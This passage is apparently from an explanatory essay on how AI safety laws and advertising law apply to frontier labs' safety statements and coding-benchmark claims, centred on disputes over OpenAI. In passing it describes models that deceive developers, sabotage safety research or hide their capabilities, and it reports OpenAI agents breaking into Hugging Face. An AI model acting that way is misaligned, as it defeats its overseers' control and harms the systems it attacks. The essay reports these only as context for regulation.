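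SB 53 also bans developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their frontier models. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

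"The best model for software engineering" isn't a claim about such a risk, so SB 53 doesn't cover it. A statement that a model is below the vendor's danger threshold for hacking clearly can fall under the ban. Exploit scores are in between. If a vendor knew that a token limit had sharply lowered its model's score on an exploit test, and cited the low score as proof that the model was safe, the ban could well apply. It is harder to apply the ban to a vendor that exaggerates a hacking score to impress customers.

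The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers added that exemption while amending the bill and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. The final maximum is $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the penalty clause names only large developers.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

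SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The developer decides most of the content, but breaking the framework is a violation. The first public dispute over this duty concerned a coding model.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) opens by calling it "the most capable agentic coding model to date". It was also the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but couldn't rule it out.

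According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company guarded against misuse by training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and using classifiers to send suspicious traffic to the weaker GPT-5.2. But the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards against misalignment, in which a model deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The group said the framework required these safeguards for any model with a High cyber rating.

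In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model had both a High cyber rating and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had written this interpretation into GPT-5.3-Codex's system card. OpenAI said the model lacked such autonomy, based on proxy tests and the opinion of its own experts, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test.

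Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous model already led public tests of how long a model can work alone, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

The second point is stronger. OpenAI called its own rule ambiguous and then interpreted it in its own favour, in a document published with the model. In the same document, OpenAI advertises the model's ability to "take on long-running tasks". The model could do this and still lack long-range autonomy, since a coding job of several hours may fall far short of OpenAI's autonomy threshold. But a vendor that advertises long independent work while denying long-range autonomy should explain what separates the two.

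SB 53 protects OpenAI less than it might seem to, because its good-faith exemption covers misleading statements but not failure to follow a framework. The size of the penalty for that failure depends on how severe the violation is. A developer may change its framework, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

No official decision on the allegation appears to have followed. In February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly put the misalignment safeguards in place, this time because its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked for a tougher version in August.

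The Midas Project made a second set of allegations in September. In May OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said that it complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices match legal requirements. According to the Midas Project, however, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so it would not fully substitute for the tiers. This allegation is much easier to check than February's,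 because anyone can search a system card for a tier.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments bring the act into line with California's law and give the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules. Those rules could make New York's law more demanding than California's.

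The RAISE Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so being based in California doesn't exempt a developer. The law firm Davis Polk describes two tiers of duties, with the heavier one for large developers, and says developers will have to file disclosures, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. These duties concern safety and don't cover claims to lead a coding benchmark.

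Illinois has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating capability claims. Under Article 53, a provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, including the results of its evaluations, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The provider must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Providers of open-weight models are exempt from both duties unless the models pose "systemic risk".

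The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires providers of such models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find. Providers must also document their evaluation criteria, their metrics and how they looked for limitations.

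Providers can use the voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to send the AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model before putting it on the market. They publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk, so a customer may never see most of the report.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to restrict or recall one. Such an order would have much the same effect as the US directive that took Fable 5 off sale in June. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request.

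A vendor could therefore break the AI Act by putting a false coding score in the documentation it gives to the AI Office. The same score in a launch post is mainly a matter for advertising law. A vendor should at least make sure the two documents agree, because an official with the documentation can compare it with the public table.

### What advertising law requires

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Its 1984 policy statement on advertising says that a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it, so a favourable outside test a month after launch doesn't make up for a lack of evidence at launch.

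The evidence a company needs depends on the claim. If an advertisement says or implies that the company has a certain kind of support, such as a test result, the company must have at least that support. For other objective claims, the FTC considers the type of product, the harm a false claim would do, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would expect.

The rule covers measurable claims such as "twice as fast" but not puffery, which is praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would take it as fact. An example of puffery is "a joy to code with."

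Under the FTC's endorsement guides, an advertiser may not use a customer quotation to make a claim that would be deceptive if the advertiser made it directly. The advertiser must also disclose any connection with the customer that readers wouldn't expect and that would affect their trust in the praise.

In 2025, the FTC applied these principles to Workado, an AI company that advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC, the tool was only 53 percent accurate on general-purpose content in independent testing, which is barely better than chance if the test had equal numbers of human and AI texts.

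In its complaint, the FTC also offered an explanation for the gap. Workado said it had developed the detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing. Coding vendors run a similar risk when they train and test on well-known open-source projects and then advertise general programming ability.

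Workado settled, and the final order is dated 28 August 2025. The company may make claims about its detector's effectiveness only if they are not misleading and it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. It must keep that evidence and notify customers. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, Workado must also file compliance reports for four years. The order binds only Workado, and a settlement isn't a court ruling. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) warns that the standard of evidence for AI performance is still developing, but will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

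### Two claims under the test

A vendor that claims "58% on Terminal-Bench" is making a measurable claim and citing its support, so it needs a real run that produced the number. OpenAI published a score of 57.9% on version 4.0 for GPT-6 Astra, and rounding that to 58% is harmless. Leaving out the version is more serious, because scores on versions 3.0 and 4.0 aren't comparable.

An accurate score can still mislead readers, who will probably assume that it comes from the model on sale, at a setting they can use. If it doesn't, the vendor should say so next to the score. Results on 66 benchmark tasks also can't support a broader claim such as "solves 58% of programming tasks".

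The vendor should also keep the evidence it relied on, as Workado must: the run logs, the settings, the rivals' scores and their sources, and a dated copy of the post. A vendor that revises a score after launch, as OpenAI seems to have done with this one, needs the evidence for both scores.

**"The best coding model"** is harder to judge because its meaning depends on context. It is probably puffery when it appears alone on a billboard, but many readers will take it to mean that the model scored highest when it appears above a table comparing the model with named rivals.

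An American appeals court dealt with a similar problem in 2000, in Pizza Hut's lawsuit against Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." The court found that the slogan was puffery on its own, but became a misleading statement of fact when Papa John's used it alongside advertisements comparing the two companies' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost, because it hadn't shown that the slogan influenced what people bought.

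By that reasoning, OpenAI's description of Astra as "the best model for software engineering to date" is likely to be a factual claim, since the post has a coding table with six models. Astra leads on only half of the table's rows. Having published the rows where Astra doesn't lead would be a weak defence for OpenAI, because the table is at the bottom of a long page.

European law is stricter about comparisons. Directive 2006/114 allows a company to compare its product with a competitor's only if the comparison is objective and covers features that are "material, relevant, verifiable and representative". In a 2006 case between the supermarkets Lidl and Colruyt, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an advertiser who leaves out the details of a comparison must tell readers where and how they can check them. A company could meet that standard fairly easily with a score on a public benchmark,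 but it would be harder to meet with Astra's lead on OpenAI's private database migration tasks.

### Rulings so far

No court, regulator or advertising body appears to have ruled on whether a benchmark claim for a language model was misleading. The nearest cases in the AI industry are Workado's and a 2024 FTC complaint against IntelliVision, which sold facial recognition software. IntelliVision had claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, and the FTC alleged that it lacked evidence for the claim. That case also ended in a settlement, but it suggests that the FTC doesn't treat a claim to be among the most accurate products on the market as puffery.

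The nearest ruling on benchmarks themselves concerns computer hardware. In 2003 the Independent Television Commission, which then regulated British television advertising, ruled against Apple for calling the Power Mac G5 "the world's fastest, most powerful personal computer". Apple had benchmark results, but the regulator found they didn't justify such a broad claim. A vendor that claims to lead a whole field because its model leads on three tests is in a similar position.

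Two lawsuits from 2026 may produce more relevant decisions. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) describes a July case alleging that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's ability to give reliable legal and business advice, a capability claim that doesn't involve a score.

The larger case, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how well it contained and monitored its models before the attack on Hugging Face. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state had said the attack fell below SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident. The complaint instead cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. *California AG Sues OpenAI For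 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

If California wins on the misleading statements, vendors will have to word the safety assurances in their blog posts as carefully as those in their SB 53 reports. Unfair competition law also covers ordinary advertising, so the state could use it against a false benchmark claim.

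Competitors can also sue over false advertising under a federal law, the Lanham Act, and they have the most to gain from correcting a table that understates their scores. They probably hold back because they publish the same kind of table, and a company that sued over a rival's coding claim could expect questions in court about the footnotes in its own tables.
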